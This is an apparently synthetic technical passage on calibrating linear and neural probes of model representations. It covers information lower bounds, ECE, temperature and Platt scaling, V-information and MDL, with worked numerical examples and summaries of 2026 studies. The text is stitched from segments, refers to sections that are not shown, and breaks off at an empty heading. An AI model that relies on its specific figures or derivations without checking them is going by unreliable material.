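Linear probes can be overconfident on outliers because a linear score has no upper limit. A vector ten times as far from the boundary as a typical one gets log-odds ten times as large, even if there were no training examples in that region. The problem can be worse in a Gaussian probe, whose log-odds can grow with the square of the distance. But a linear probe's output still doesn't show whether a vector is unlike the training data, and one outlier on the wrong side of the boundary can lower the log-likelihood as much as dozens of ordinary errors.

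### A 66% probe with an information estimate of zero

The setup in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, June 2026) has all the conditions that lead to this problem. The researchers trained five variants of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Each variant generates a series of internal vectors between processing the picture and answering, and the variants differ in how training shapes those vectors. To find out where the answer becomes readable, the researchers probed the vector that the model's output layer uses to produce its answer.

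The probe was a logistic regression with C = 1 that used 2,048 standardised features to predict which of four letters was the correct answer. The benchmark has only 191 questions. Five-fold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest in rotation, so each probe was trained on about 153 questions and had more than 13 features per training example.

The correct answers are unevenly distributed across the four letters (71, 70, 27 and 23), so the label entropy is 1.83 bits and always choosing the most common letter would give 37% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues computed the information estimate in nats and replaced negative values with zero. The table gives their results in bits with the negative values restored, along with the Fano bound, calculated here from their accuracies.

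| Model variant | Probe accuracy (± standard error) | Log loss (bits) | Information estimate (bits) | Estimate as published (bits) | Fano bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1% ± 2.2 | 1.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| N-LVR | 66.0% ± 3.3 | 1.89 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D-LVR | 64.9% ± 2.4 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% ± 4.8 | 2.82 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.04 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% ± 1.7 | 2.79 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |

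The Fano bounds are about 0.31, 0.25, 0.23, 0.03 and 0.01 nats, while the published estimates are 0.116, 0, 0.145, 0 and 0. Accuracy alone therefore gives a tighter bound than log loss for every variant. LVR has the highest accuracy but D-LVR has the highest information estimate, so the best probe also depends on which score is used.

The clearest case is N-LVR, which Zhang and colleagues trained with added noise. Its probe is right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, but its published information estimate is zero. This estimate is far too low, because N-LVR itself answers 71.7% of the questions correctly, more than any other variant, and produces those answers from the vector that the probe reads. By the Fano bound, that accuracy requires about 0.52 bits of information about the correct letter.

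With 191 questions, these figures are uncertain. If N-LVR's true probe accuracy were two standard errors lower, at 59.4%, its Fano bound would be 0.21 bits, still well above zero. The bounds for the two P-LVR variants are too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues give no standard errors for log loss. If the penalties on individual questions had a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average penalty would have a standard error of 0.14 bits, so the true value behind N-LVR's estimate of −0.06 could easily be slightly positive. Averaging accuracy over five separately trained probes does not inflate the Fano bound, because the bound at the average accuracy is never higher than the average of the five bounds.

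All five log losses exceed the Fano test's threshold, by 0.28, 0.42, 0.13, 1.03 and 0.98 bits. The 0.13-bit gap for D-LVR could be partly due to chance, but the others are strong evidence of miscalibration. The test does not show whether the probes are overconfident or underconfident. Zhang and colleagues take the high log loss of N-LVR's probe as a sign of low confidence. They suggest that the probe is accurate but "uncertainty-rich", because training with noise may have produced a smoother representation.

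The log losses of the P-LVR variants are too high for caution to explain. They are about 2.8 bits (1.954 and 1.935 nats), while a probe that gave every letter 25% would score 2 bits (ln 4, or 1.386 nats). Even if every correct prediction by the P-LVR-2 probe had the maximum loss of 2 bits, its errors would average 3.6 bits. If correct predictions had almost no loss, the errors would average 5.7 bits. When this probe was wrong, it therefore typically gave the true letter a probability between 2% and 8%, well below chance.

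N-LVR's log loss of 1.89 bits (1.307 nats) is below 2 bits, so it could come from either hesitancy or overconfidence. If the probe stated the same confidence on every question and divided the remaining probability equally among the other three letters, then at 66% accuracy a confidence of either 29% or about 93% would produce this log loss. At 29% the probe would be extremely hesitant, and at 93% it would be clearly overconfident. Its average stated confidence would show which is closer to the truth.

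Overconfidence seems more likely, because the N-LVR probe had the same number of features, the same few training questions and the same weak penalty as the P-LVR probes, which certainly made confident errors. Until someone examines the N-LVR probe's stated probabilities, its published log loss is not evidence that noise gave N-LVR a smoother or more uncertain representation.

Replacing negative estimates with zero also discarded useful information. Across the five variants, probe log loss correlated at −0.96 with the models' accuracy on the benchmark. Since the label entropy is constant, the unaltered information estimates would have a correlation of +0.96. Setting three of the five to zero reduced the correlation to 0.58. Both figures are imprecise because there are only five variants.

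### Linear and multilayer probes of answer correctness

Other 2026 studies measured calibration directly. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. Kale used five openly available models and questions that tested factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale reduced each of the models' vectors to 128 features and compared four kinds of probe, with 600 training and 400 test examples per subject. The table gives the average ECE for probes that used vectors taken after the model had answered.

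| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Kale attributes the neural probes' poor calibration to overfitting, and the size of the calibration errors supports this. If a two-label probe outputs only probabilities close to 0 or 1, its ECE is approximately its error rate, so we would expect an ECE of 0.48 from such a probe if it were wrong nearly half the time. An underconfident probe could reach 0.48 only by being right almost always while outputting probabilities near 50%, which is implausible for a task this difficult.

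We can translate ECE into a minimum loss of information. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, an ECE of e on a two-label task implies at least 2.89 × e² bits of miscalibration. For mathematics, this gives 0.14 bits for logistic regression and 0.67 bits for the one-layer neural network. The actual loss can be much larger, because the difference between 99% and 99.9999% confidence barely affects ECE but can substantially change log loss. Small test sets tend to inflate ECE, so these minimums are approximate.

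More training data improved calibration, as the theory predicts. Averaged over the five models and three subjects, the ECE of Kale's linear probes on vectors taken after the answer fell from 0.25 with 25 training examples to 0.17 with 500. But linear probes are not always better calibrated than neural ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a multilayer probe had the lowest ECE of the confidence signals before recalibration. A linear probe had the best Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, but only narrowly (0.198 versus 0.202). The disadvantage of neural probes in Kale's experiment may therefore depend on its small training sets and on the training method.

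### Medical questions in four writing styles

A probe can also become miscalibrated when its inputs change. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They paired each of 500 questions with one right and one wrong answer, then had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and colloquial writing.

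They trained logistic-regression probes on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. The training set had 800 vectors, each with 2,304 to 4,096 features depending on the language model, and the penalty was again C = 1. The results for Llama-3-8B show the effect of changing the style. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and the best cutoff is the predicted probability that best separated correct from incorrect answers in the test data.

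| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | Best cutoff | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 74% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 65% | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 63% | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probes were already miscalibrated on textbook prose, the style they were trained on. Their average ECE there was 0.22 across the four language models, and their average accuracy was 70%. If the probes were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 92%. Every combination of model and style had an ECE of at least 0.19, and the highest was 0.395. On the half of the test set that Mishra and colleagues reserved for comparing recalibration methods, the average ECE over all 16 combinations was 0.341.

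Changing the style moved the scores in inconsistent directions. The best cutoff was 0.04 for colloquial writing and 1.00 after rounding for clinical notes, where nearly all the probabilities were therefore crowded at one end of the scale. A shift like this affects every vector similarly, so the probe can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones while its probabilities become meaningless.

Accuracy suffers too, because it depends on the cutoff. On clinical notes, the probe for another model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 53.5% of the time at a cutoff of 0.5 and 61.5% at the best cutoff. Mishra and colleagues found the best cutoffs on the test data, so the 61.5% is optimistic.

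One of the most confident mistakes was on a question about p-values, where the Llama-3-8B probe gave the wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. The first error adds at least 11 bits of log loss, even allowing for rounding, and the second adds 8.4 bits. In a test set of 200 answers, this one question would raise the average log loss by about 0.1 bits. The probe also gave a probability of 0.000 to a correct statement that bromocriptine was *not* the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Mishra and colleagues suggest that probes which learn mostly from affirmative statements treat negation as a sign of error.

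Averaged over the four models, the ECE on clinical notes was 0.34, which implies at least 0.33 bits of miscalibration. Probes with an average AUROC of 0.63 are unlikely to extract that much information, so their information estimates would probably be negative. Their AUROC is still above the chance level of 0.5, which shows that some of the signal remains, but a researcher who relied on log-likelihood might conclude that the models stop representing whether medical statements are true when doctors write in shorthand.

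Other studies have found that a change of data harms a probe's calibration more than its ranking. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested linear probes on four reasoning models, using both the mathematics benchmark that supplied the training data and a different one. AUROC was close to 1 on both at most layers, but ECE on the new benchmark varied erratically from layer to layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a linear probe's ranking carried over to a new mathematics benchmark but its probability scale did not. In Kale's experiment, probes applied to the model's vectors from before it answered had an average ECE of 0.23 on the kind of questions they were trained on and 0.31 on a different dataset in the same subject.

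Calibration can be more robust in large networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some recent model families, calibration deteriorated so slowly as conditions changed that the loss of accuracy was probably the greater practical concern. But those were complete classifiers with large training sets, and a probe fitted to a few hundred examples has much less data from which to learn which differences between inputs are irrelevant.

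## Recalibrating a probe before scoring it

A miscalibrated probe can separate the labels well and still have a poor log loss. Recalibration keeps the trained probe's scores and uses held-out labelled examples to adjust only how those scores are converted into probabilities. The log loss afterwards mostly reflects how well the scores separate the labels, and the drop in log loss shows how badly the original probabilities were scaled.

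### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number, the temperature T. For a probe with two labels and log-odds z, the new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With more than two labels, a researcher divides each label's score by the temperature T before the softmax. The researcher chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set, which is separate from the training and test data. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which label has the highest score, so the accuracy stays the same.

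Probe A, from the earlier comparison, is right on 90% of examples with two balanced labels but always assigns its predicted label a probability of 99.9%, which is a log-odds of 9.96 bits. Its log loss would be lowest at a probability of 90%, which is a log-odds of 3.17 bits, so the best temperature is 9.96 / 3.17 = 3.14. Dividing the log-odds by this temperature raises the information estimate from 0.002 to 0.531 bits without changing any decisions. Probe A now scores above the less accurate probe B, whose estimate is 0.278 bits.

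The value of T depends on what the researcher minimises. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) picks the temperature with the lowest ECE. Log loss is the better target for an information estimate, because a temperature chosen for ECE may not give the tightest bound.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a slope a and a bias b:

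p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression, with a slope and a bias, whose only input is the probe's score. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to hold the original predictor fixed and minimise log loss on held-out data. The bias can move the cutoff between the labels and so correct a probe that favours one of them. A positive slope keeps the examples in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* found a positive slope in all 22 of its model-task combinations.

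Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all functions with that property, it picks the one with the lowest loss on the calibration set. The result is a step function, and all the scores on one step get the same probability.

| Method, with two labels | What it fits | Decisions | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number | unchanged | unchanged |
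| Platt scaling | two numbers | can change | unchanged if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase | can change | can gain ties but no reversals |

With three or more labels, temperature scaling still doesn't change which label the probe predicts for each example, but it can change how examples rank by the probability of a particular label. This happens because that probability also depends on the other labels' scores, which differ between examples.

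### Why the estimate is still a lower bound

Let g be the fitted adjustment and q the original probe. The recalibrated probe, q′ = g(q), assigns a probability to every label for every vector, just as q did. The earlier derivation of the bound works for any such predictor, however someone arrived at it, so

H(Y) − expected log loss of q′ = I(Y;R) − KL(p‖q′) ≤ I(Y;R)

A badly chosen g makes the bound looser but not invalid.

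The proof treats g as fixed before the test examples are drawn. If a researcher fits g on the test set, the estimate will be too high on average. By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting k numbers on n test examples inflates the estimate by about 1.44 × k/n bits. For one temperature and 1,000 examples, that is 0.0014 bits, which hardly matters. Isotonic regression can fit dozens of steps, so fitting it on the test set is riskier.

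### Calibration error and refinement error

As shown earlier, log loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error equals H(Y) − I(Y;S), where S is the list of probabilities the probe outputs. Berta and colleagues prove that it is also the lowest expected log loss that any adjustment of those probabilities can achieve. The ideal adjustment replaces each probability with the true frequency of the label among the examples that receive it, and calibration error is the loss this removes. Probe A's log loss of 0.998 bits splits into 0.469 bits of refinement error and 0.529 bits of calibration error.

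A one-to-one adjustment, such as temperature scaling, leaves refinement error unchanged. Isotonic regression can increase it by merging scores that carried different information.

Finding the ideal adjustment requires unlimited data. In practice, the log loss after temperature scaling provides an estimate of refinement error, which is usually too high because one temperature can't correct every calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that a temperature is enough for a linear classifier if the two labels are equally common and their vectors follow Gaussians with the same covariance and opposite means. If the labels are unbalanced or the data isn't centred on zero, the correction also needs a bias.

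A temperature-scaled probe can still have a negative information estimate. For the English nouns from the first section, 27% of which are plural, even an infinite temperature only brings the probe to 50% on every noun, which gives a log loss of 1 bit and an estimate of −0.16 bits. Platt scaling can always predict the label frequencies by setting the slope to zero, so with enough calibration data its estimate should not end up below zero.

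### Choosing when to stop training

Berta and colleagues use the split to decide when to stop training. After every epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the remaining log loss. They keep the classifier from the epoch with the lowest loss and apply temperature scaling to it.

They compared this rule with others by training two image classifiers ten times on each of three datasets. The table shows the average test log loss for the smaller classifier, ResNet-18, converted from nats. Every loss was measured after a final temperature scaling, so the differences come from the choice of epoch.

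| Dataset | Stop at best log loss (bits) | Stop at best accuracy (bits) | Stop at best log loss after scaling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.464 | 1.444 | 1.418 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.173 | 0.179 | 0.172 |

The new rule lowered log loss by about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100, and made almost no difference on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%.

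They then tried 196 tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier. The rule helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy to show a clear advantage. Many probes have only a few hundred labelled examples in total, so the stopping rule may not help them much, even where fitting a single temperature after training does.

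### Outliers and cruder repairs

One temperature treats all scores alike, which fails if a probe is reasonable on most examples and wildly overconfident on a few. Suppose that, with two balanced labels, a probe states 90% on 99% of the examples and is right on 90% of those. On the remaining 1%, its log-odds are 300 bits and it is right only half the time. With unlimited calibration data, the repairs would give these estimates:

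| Repair | Information estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.96 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.006 |
| Clipping to between 1% and 99% | 0.50 |
| Mixing in 2% of the label frequencies | 0.50 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.52 |
| Information in the confusion matrix | 0.52 |
| Ideal recalibration | 0.53 |

The best temperature is about 89, which limits the damage from the outliers but also reduces the ordinary predictions from 90% to 50.6%, removing almost all the useful signal. Platt scaling does no better here because the errors are symmetrical, so the best bias is zero.

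The Gaussian probes of BERT probably had this problem. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* attributes their negative estimates to poor calibration. If every Gaussian were too narrow by a similar factor, a temperature could correct the resulting overconfidence. But neurons with extreme values would push the temperature far higher than most predictions need.

Clipping replaces any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. It discards differences in confidence beyond the limits, including justified ones. With limits of 1% and 99%, the loss is at least 0.014 bits for a correct prediction and at most 6.6 bits for a wrong one. Clipping works better for rare outliers than for general overconfidence. On probe A, the same limits raise the estimate to only 0.32 bits, compared with 0.531 bits from temperature scaling.

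Mixing replaces the probe's probabilities with a weighted average:

q′(y|r) = (1 − λ) q(y|r) + λ p(y)

Here p(y) is the frequency of the label and λ is a small weight. Each penalty is then at most log₂(1/λ) bits above the penalty for guessing from label frequencies, and mixing raises it by at most log₂(1/(1 − λ)) bits. For λ = 0.02, these limits are 5.6 and 0.03 bits. Mixing reduces the reward for being nearly certain and right. With unbalanced labels, it can also change decisions. If a probe gives a noun a 55% probability of being plural and λ is 0.2, the mixture can lower that to 49.4%, which changes the decision to singular.

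Clipping limits and mixing weights are also fitted adjustments, so a researcher should choose them in advance or on the calibration set. Trying several on the test data and reporting the best would inflate the estimate.

The third repair is cruder. It ignores the stated probabilities and uses the mutual information between guess and label, computed from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each guess occurs with each true label. Confident errors have no special effect on this score, but it discards all the probe's information about which guesses are reliable. For the cat and dog classifier discussed earlier, it gives 0.570 bits instead of 0.697.

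Small test sets inflate this figure too. With C labels and N test examples, a useless probe would score about 0.72 × (C − 1)²/N bits on average. With 200 examples, that is 0.004 bits for two labels and 0.29 bits for ten. To avoid the bias, a researcher can measure how often each label occurs with each guess in the calibration set, then score those frequencies as predictions on the test set. The result is an ordinary information estimate and, in expectation, a valid lower bound.

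### Small calibration sets

Fitting a temperature takes little data. With 100 calibration examples, the error in T would typically reduce probe A's gain of 0.529 bits by less than 0.01 bits.

Recalibration can fail badly if the probe makes no errors on the calibration set, which happens to probe A in 12% of sets of 20 examples. Log loss on such a set is lowest as the temperature approaches zero, which makes the probe completely certain, so any error on the test set has an infinite penalty. Berta and colleagues prevent this by mixing the probe's probabilities with equal probabilities for all labels, which get a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the calibration set. With 20 examples, this limits the penalty for an error to 5.4 bits, and probe A would still have an estimate of 0.43 bits.

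Isotonic regression is more fragile. The highest and lowest steps of the staircase often contain examples of only one label, and there the method assigns the other label a probability of exactly zero. In Berta and colleagues' comparison, it did considerably worse than temperature scaling even with the same safeguard. It is better suited to large calibration sets like those in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which studied multilingual language models and used at least 12,000 examples.

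Mishra and colleagues recalibrated their probes of medical answers with much less data. They split their held-out answers into two halves of about 100, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one half, and measured ECE on the other. The table shows the results averaged over four language models.

| Style | ECE before | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
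| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed 60% of the average ECE. This lowered the minimum miscalibration consistent with the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.05 bits, by the conversion in the previous section. Isotonic regression removed about 30% of the average ECE, a result Mishra and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

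Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style ended with an ECE below 0.05, the usual threshold for good calibration, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient. But that threshold is too strict for a test this small. If 100 answers were spread evenly over five of the ten groups used to compute ECE, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.08 by chance. The result for textbook writing is therefore about as good as this test could measure. The higher values for patient and colloquial writing suggest that some miscalibration remained.

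Part of the error may come from the cutoff. On colloquial writing, the best cutoff for the Llama-3-8B probe was 0.04, which would have raised accuracy from 63% to 68%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. Platt scaling can make it only if it includes a bias term, and Mishra and colleagues say their version has one parameter. If they left out the bias, their results understate what standard Platt scaling could do.

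Platt scaling also reduced the penalty for their most confident mistake, on the question about p-values. The wrong answer's probability of being correct fell from 1.000 to 0.795 and the right answer's rose from 0.003 to 0.249, so the combined penalty fell from at least 19 bits to 4.3. The wrong answer still scores higher than the right one, because an adjustment that preserves order can't fix a ranking error.

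### When the calibration data differ from the test data

Recalibration can correct probabilities only for data that resembles the calibration set. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles had to name a word that the other model had learned to conceal, and the researchers compared several ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in its answer.

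There were 20 secret words. In one test, Torrielli and colleagues fitted the adjustments on a random half of the answers. In the other, they fitted them on answers about ten of the words and tested them on the other ten. These are the ECEs for the oracle based on Qwen3-8B:

| Measure of confidence | Test data | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 answers | random half | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
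| Agreement among 20 answers | new words | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the answer | random half | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.018 |
| Probability of the answer | new words | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 |
| Number written by the oracle | random half | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.009 |
| Number written by the oracle | new words | 0.691 | 0.354 | 0.219 |

On a random half, Platt scaling brought every measure close to perfect calibration. On new words it helped much less, and for agreement among answers it was worse than no adjustment. The oracles' accuracy varied about tenfold from word to word, so its bias term had probably adapted to the average accuracy on the ten calibration words. However, for an oracle based on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the answer's probability to 0.030 in both tests.

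Temperature scaling has a different limit when applied to the written numbers. The oracle nearly always wrote a high number but was right only 41% of the time, and no positive temperature can move a probability from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.009, even though the numbers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516). The recalibrated confidence must therefore have stayed close to 41% for every answer, and an information estimate would have stayed near zero.

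A single adjustment for a probe that handles several kinds of input may be right on average but wrong for each kind. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) groups similar examples and fits a separate Platt scaling for each group. The same approach could give medical probes one adjustment per writing style, though each style would need its own calibration data.

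### Does recalibration make the probe more complex?

Temperature scaling turns a linear probe into another linear probe with the same boundary, because dividing the scores by T is the same as dividing every weight and the bias by T. Platt scaling also produces a linear probe, with rescaled weights and a new bias. Training could in principle have found either one, so researchers who prefer simple probes have little reason to object that recalibration adds a second trained model. Berta and colleagues point out that for a neural probe, temperature scaling only rescales the last layer.

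Isotonic regression goes beyond the original family, because its probabilities form a step function of the score, which no linear probe produces. But its only input is the probe's score, not the vector, so it can't learn to detect a property that the score doesn't reflect.

The stronger objection to recalibration is that it uses labelled examples that could have gone into training. When labels are scarce, training without those examples may make the probe worse at separating the classes. Comparisons between representations are fair only if every probe, including control probes trained on random labels, gets the same number of calibration examples and the same kind of adjustment.

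Recalibration also slightly changes what is measured. Bayesian mutual information includes the effect of a learner's overconfidence, so a probe with a temperature fitted afterwards is a different learner with its own curve. This distinction doesn't matter when the goal is a lower bound on the information in the vectors. For that purpose, the recalibrated probe is better whenever its expected log loss is lower.

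## Usable information and description length

Mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract a property from a vector, so a label that a linear probe can recover counts the same as one that takes an elaborate computation. V-information and description length both depend on this difficulty, but they are computed from log loss, so confident errors can distort them.

### Information for a limited family of probes

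Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to illustrate the problem. An intercepted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans before and after decryption, but only the decrypted text is useful to someone who can't break the cipher.

Their measure therefore starts with a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear probes. V-information is the drop in the family's best achievable log loss when its members may see the representation:

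I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y|R) is the lowest expected log loss that probes in V can reach when given the vector, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. A linear probe without a vector still has its bias, which can reproduce the label frequencies, so H_V(Y) equals the label entropy for linear probes. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

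Suppose a vector has two entries, each independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label records whether they match. The vector determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But neither entry alone helps predict the label, and a linear probe can do no better on log loss than predict 50% every time, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. If a later layer of the network multiplies the two entries together, a linear probe can read the label from the product, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. Like Bayesian mutual information, V-information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality.

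*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) uses this idea to describe how training can make information easier to use without adding any. Two checkpoints of the language model OLMo both had 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems, but after the same further training their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy, not V-information, so confident errors could not affect the comparison.

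### Why a negative value signals a failure

Xu and colleagues require V to include probes that ignore their input. If any probe in V can output a given list of probabilities, V must also contain a probe that outputs that list for every vector. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can all be zero.

V-information therefore can't be negative. Without the vector, the best predictor gives the same probabilities for every example. Some probe in V gives those same probabilities whatever the vector is, and the best probe in V does at least as well, so H_V(Y|R) is at most H_V(Y).

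A trained probe is only one member of its family, and its expected log loss can't be lower than the family's best. For any family that can reproduce the label frequencies,

expected information estimate ≤ I_V(R→Y) ≤ I(Y;R)

A negative estimate of V-information thus means that training missed a better probe in the family or that the test sample was unrepresentative. For example, the family of Gaussian probes used on BERT includes one with identical Gaussians for every label, which ignores the vector and outputs the label frequencies. The true V-information for that family is at least zero, so the normalised estimate of −1,067 results from how the probes were fitted.

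The two inequalities correspond to two reasons an estimate can fall short of the mutual information: the limits of the probe family and poor training. On the matching-entries task, a linear probe that always predicts 50% misses a full bit of mutual information, but its estimate of zero is correct for linear V-information, which is defined to include the limits of linear probes. Poor training makes an estimate fall short of the V-information too. If the overconfident probe A is linear, its temperature-scaled version is also linear, so the linear V-information is at least 0.531 bits and the original estimate of 0.002 bits is far too low.

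The probe family itself can also cause confident errors. On the matching-entries task, a linear probe can get three of the four possible vectors right, for 75% accuracy. If its log-odds favour the correct label by 2 bits on each of those three, linearity means they must favour the wrong label by 6 bits on the fourth. The average log loss is then 1.75 bits, worse than the 1 bit from guessing. Shrinking the weights reduces the loss, but never below 1 bit. A probe can therefore be 75% accurate when the true V-information of its family is zero, even though the Fano bound means that this accuracy guarantees some mutual information.

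Large penalties also make V-information harder to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error when the same examples are used for fitting and scoring. Their bound, like McAllester and Stratos's margin of error, grows with the largest possible penalty. With 5,000 examples, 95% confidence and a probability floor of 10^−15, one term of the bound is 3.8 bits, four times McAllester and Stratos's margin. The bound does not apply to linear probes with unrestricted weights, because their penalties have no cap.

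### V-information and accuracy during training

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, tracked both scores while training four BERT-era language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained all the weights of each model, so V was the family of functions the model could compute with any setting of its weights, rather than a family of probes on fixed vectors.

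For the first three of ten epochs, the four models gave similar estimates of V-information on held-out data. The estimates then diverged and fell. By epoch ten, every model's estimate was at its lowest, but its accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that V-information reveals overfitting sooner than accuracy does. The V-information itself never changed, because the data and the family stayed the same. The later models were worse members of the family, so their estimates were looser lower bounds on the V-information.

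Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the decline to the models becoming less certain about the correct label long before they started to predict the wrong one. That may be part of the explanation, but with three labels a correct prediction can add at most 1.58 bits to the loss, and a wrong one can add far more. On the ten test examples that BERT handled worst, it gave the true label a probability between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,000. (Some of these examples were mislabeled, such as one in which "The woman is not laughing" was marked as following from a description of a woman laughing.) Growing confidence in a few errors would produce the same curves, and the published averages don't distinguish the two explanations. Ethayarajh and colleagues left better calibration to future work.

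### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

V-information describes the best probe in a family, however many examples it would take to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that also depends on how quickly a probe learns. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. The description length is the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

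If Alice and Bob shared a trained probe, Alice could send each label in about −log₂ q(y|r) bits, so the whole message would be as long as the probe's total log loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and the message must somehow convey it too. The online code does this without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ C bits per label for C possible labels.
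3. Both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the second block.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ qᵢ(yⱼ | rⱼ)

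where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the block from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Apart from the first block, the description length is therefore a sum of held-out log losses from probes trained on more and more data. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains, such a scheme differs from cross-validation in that it predicts every outcome exactly once and never uses later data to predict earlier data.

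A property that is easy to extract has a short code because even the early probes predict it well. Researchers often report compression, the length of a code that uses log₂ C bits for every label divided by the length of the online code. Higher compression is better, but *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) reports the inverse ratio, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

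### Early errors stay in the total

Suppose Alice sends 800 binary labels, half of each value, in five blocks. The first two probes have little training data and are badly overconfident, but the later ones are calibrated.

| Labels in block | Labels used for training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Bits (rounded) | Bits if calibrated (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | no probe | 50% | 50 | 50 |
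| 50 | 50 | 70% | 99.9% | 150 | 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 99% | 134 | 72 |
| 200 | 200 | 90% | 90% | 94 | 94 |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 95% | 115 | 115 |
| 800 in total | | | | 542 | 375 |

The two overconfident probes encode 19% of the labels but use 52% of the bits. Their 35 errors make the message 167 bits longer than it would be with calibrated probes, and nothing later can remove those bits, so compression falls from 2.1 to 1.5.

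This can reverse a comparison. Suppose probes on a second representation are calibrated throughout and match the first two accuracies, but never exceed 85%. Their total is 532 bits, slightly less than the first representation's 542, so the second representation appears better even though probes on the first end up with a third as many errors. An ordinary information estimate from the final probe would not have this problem, because it ignores the earlier probes.

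### Real labels and control labels

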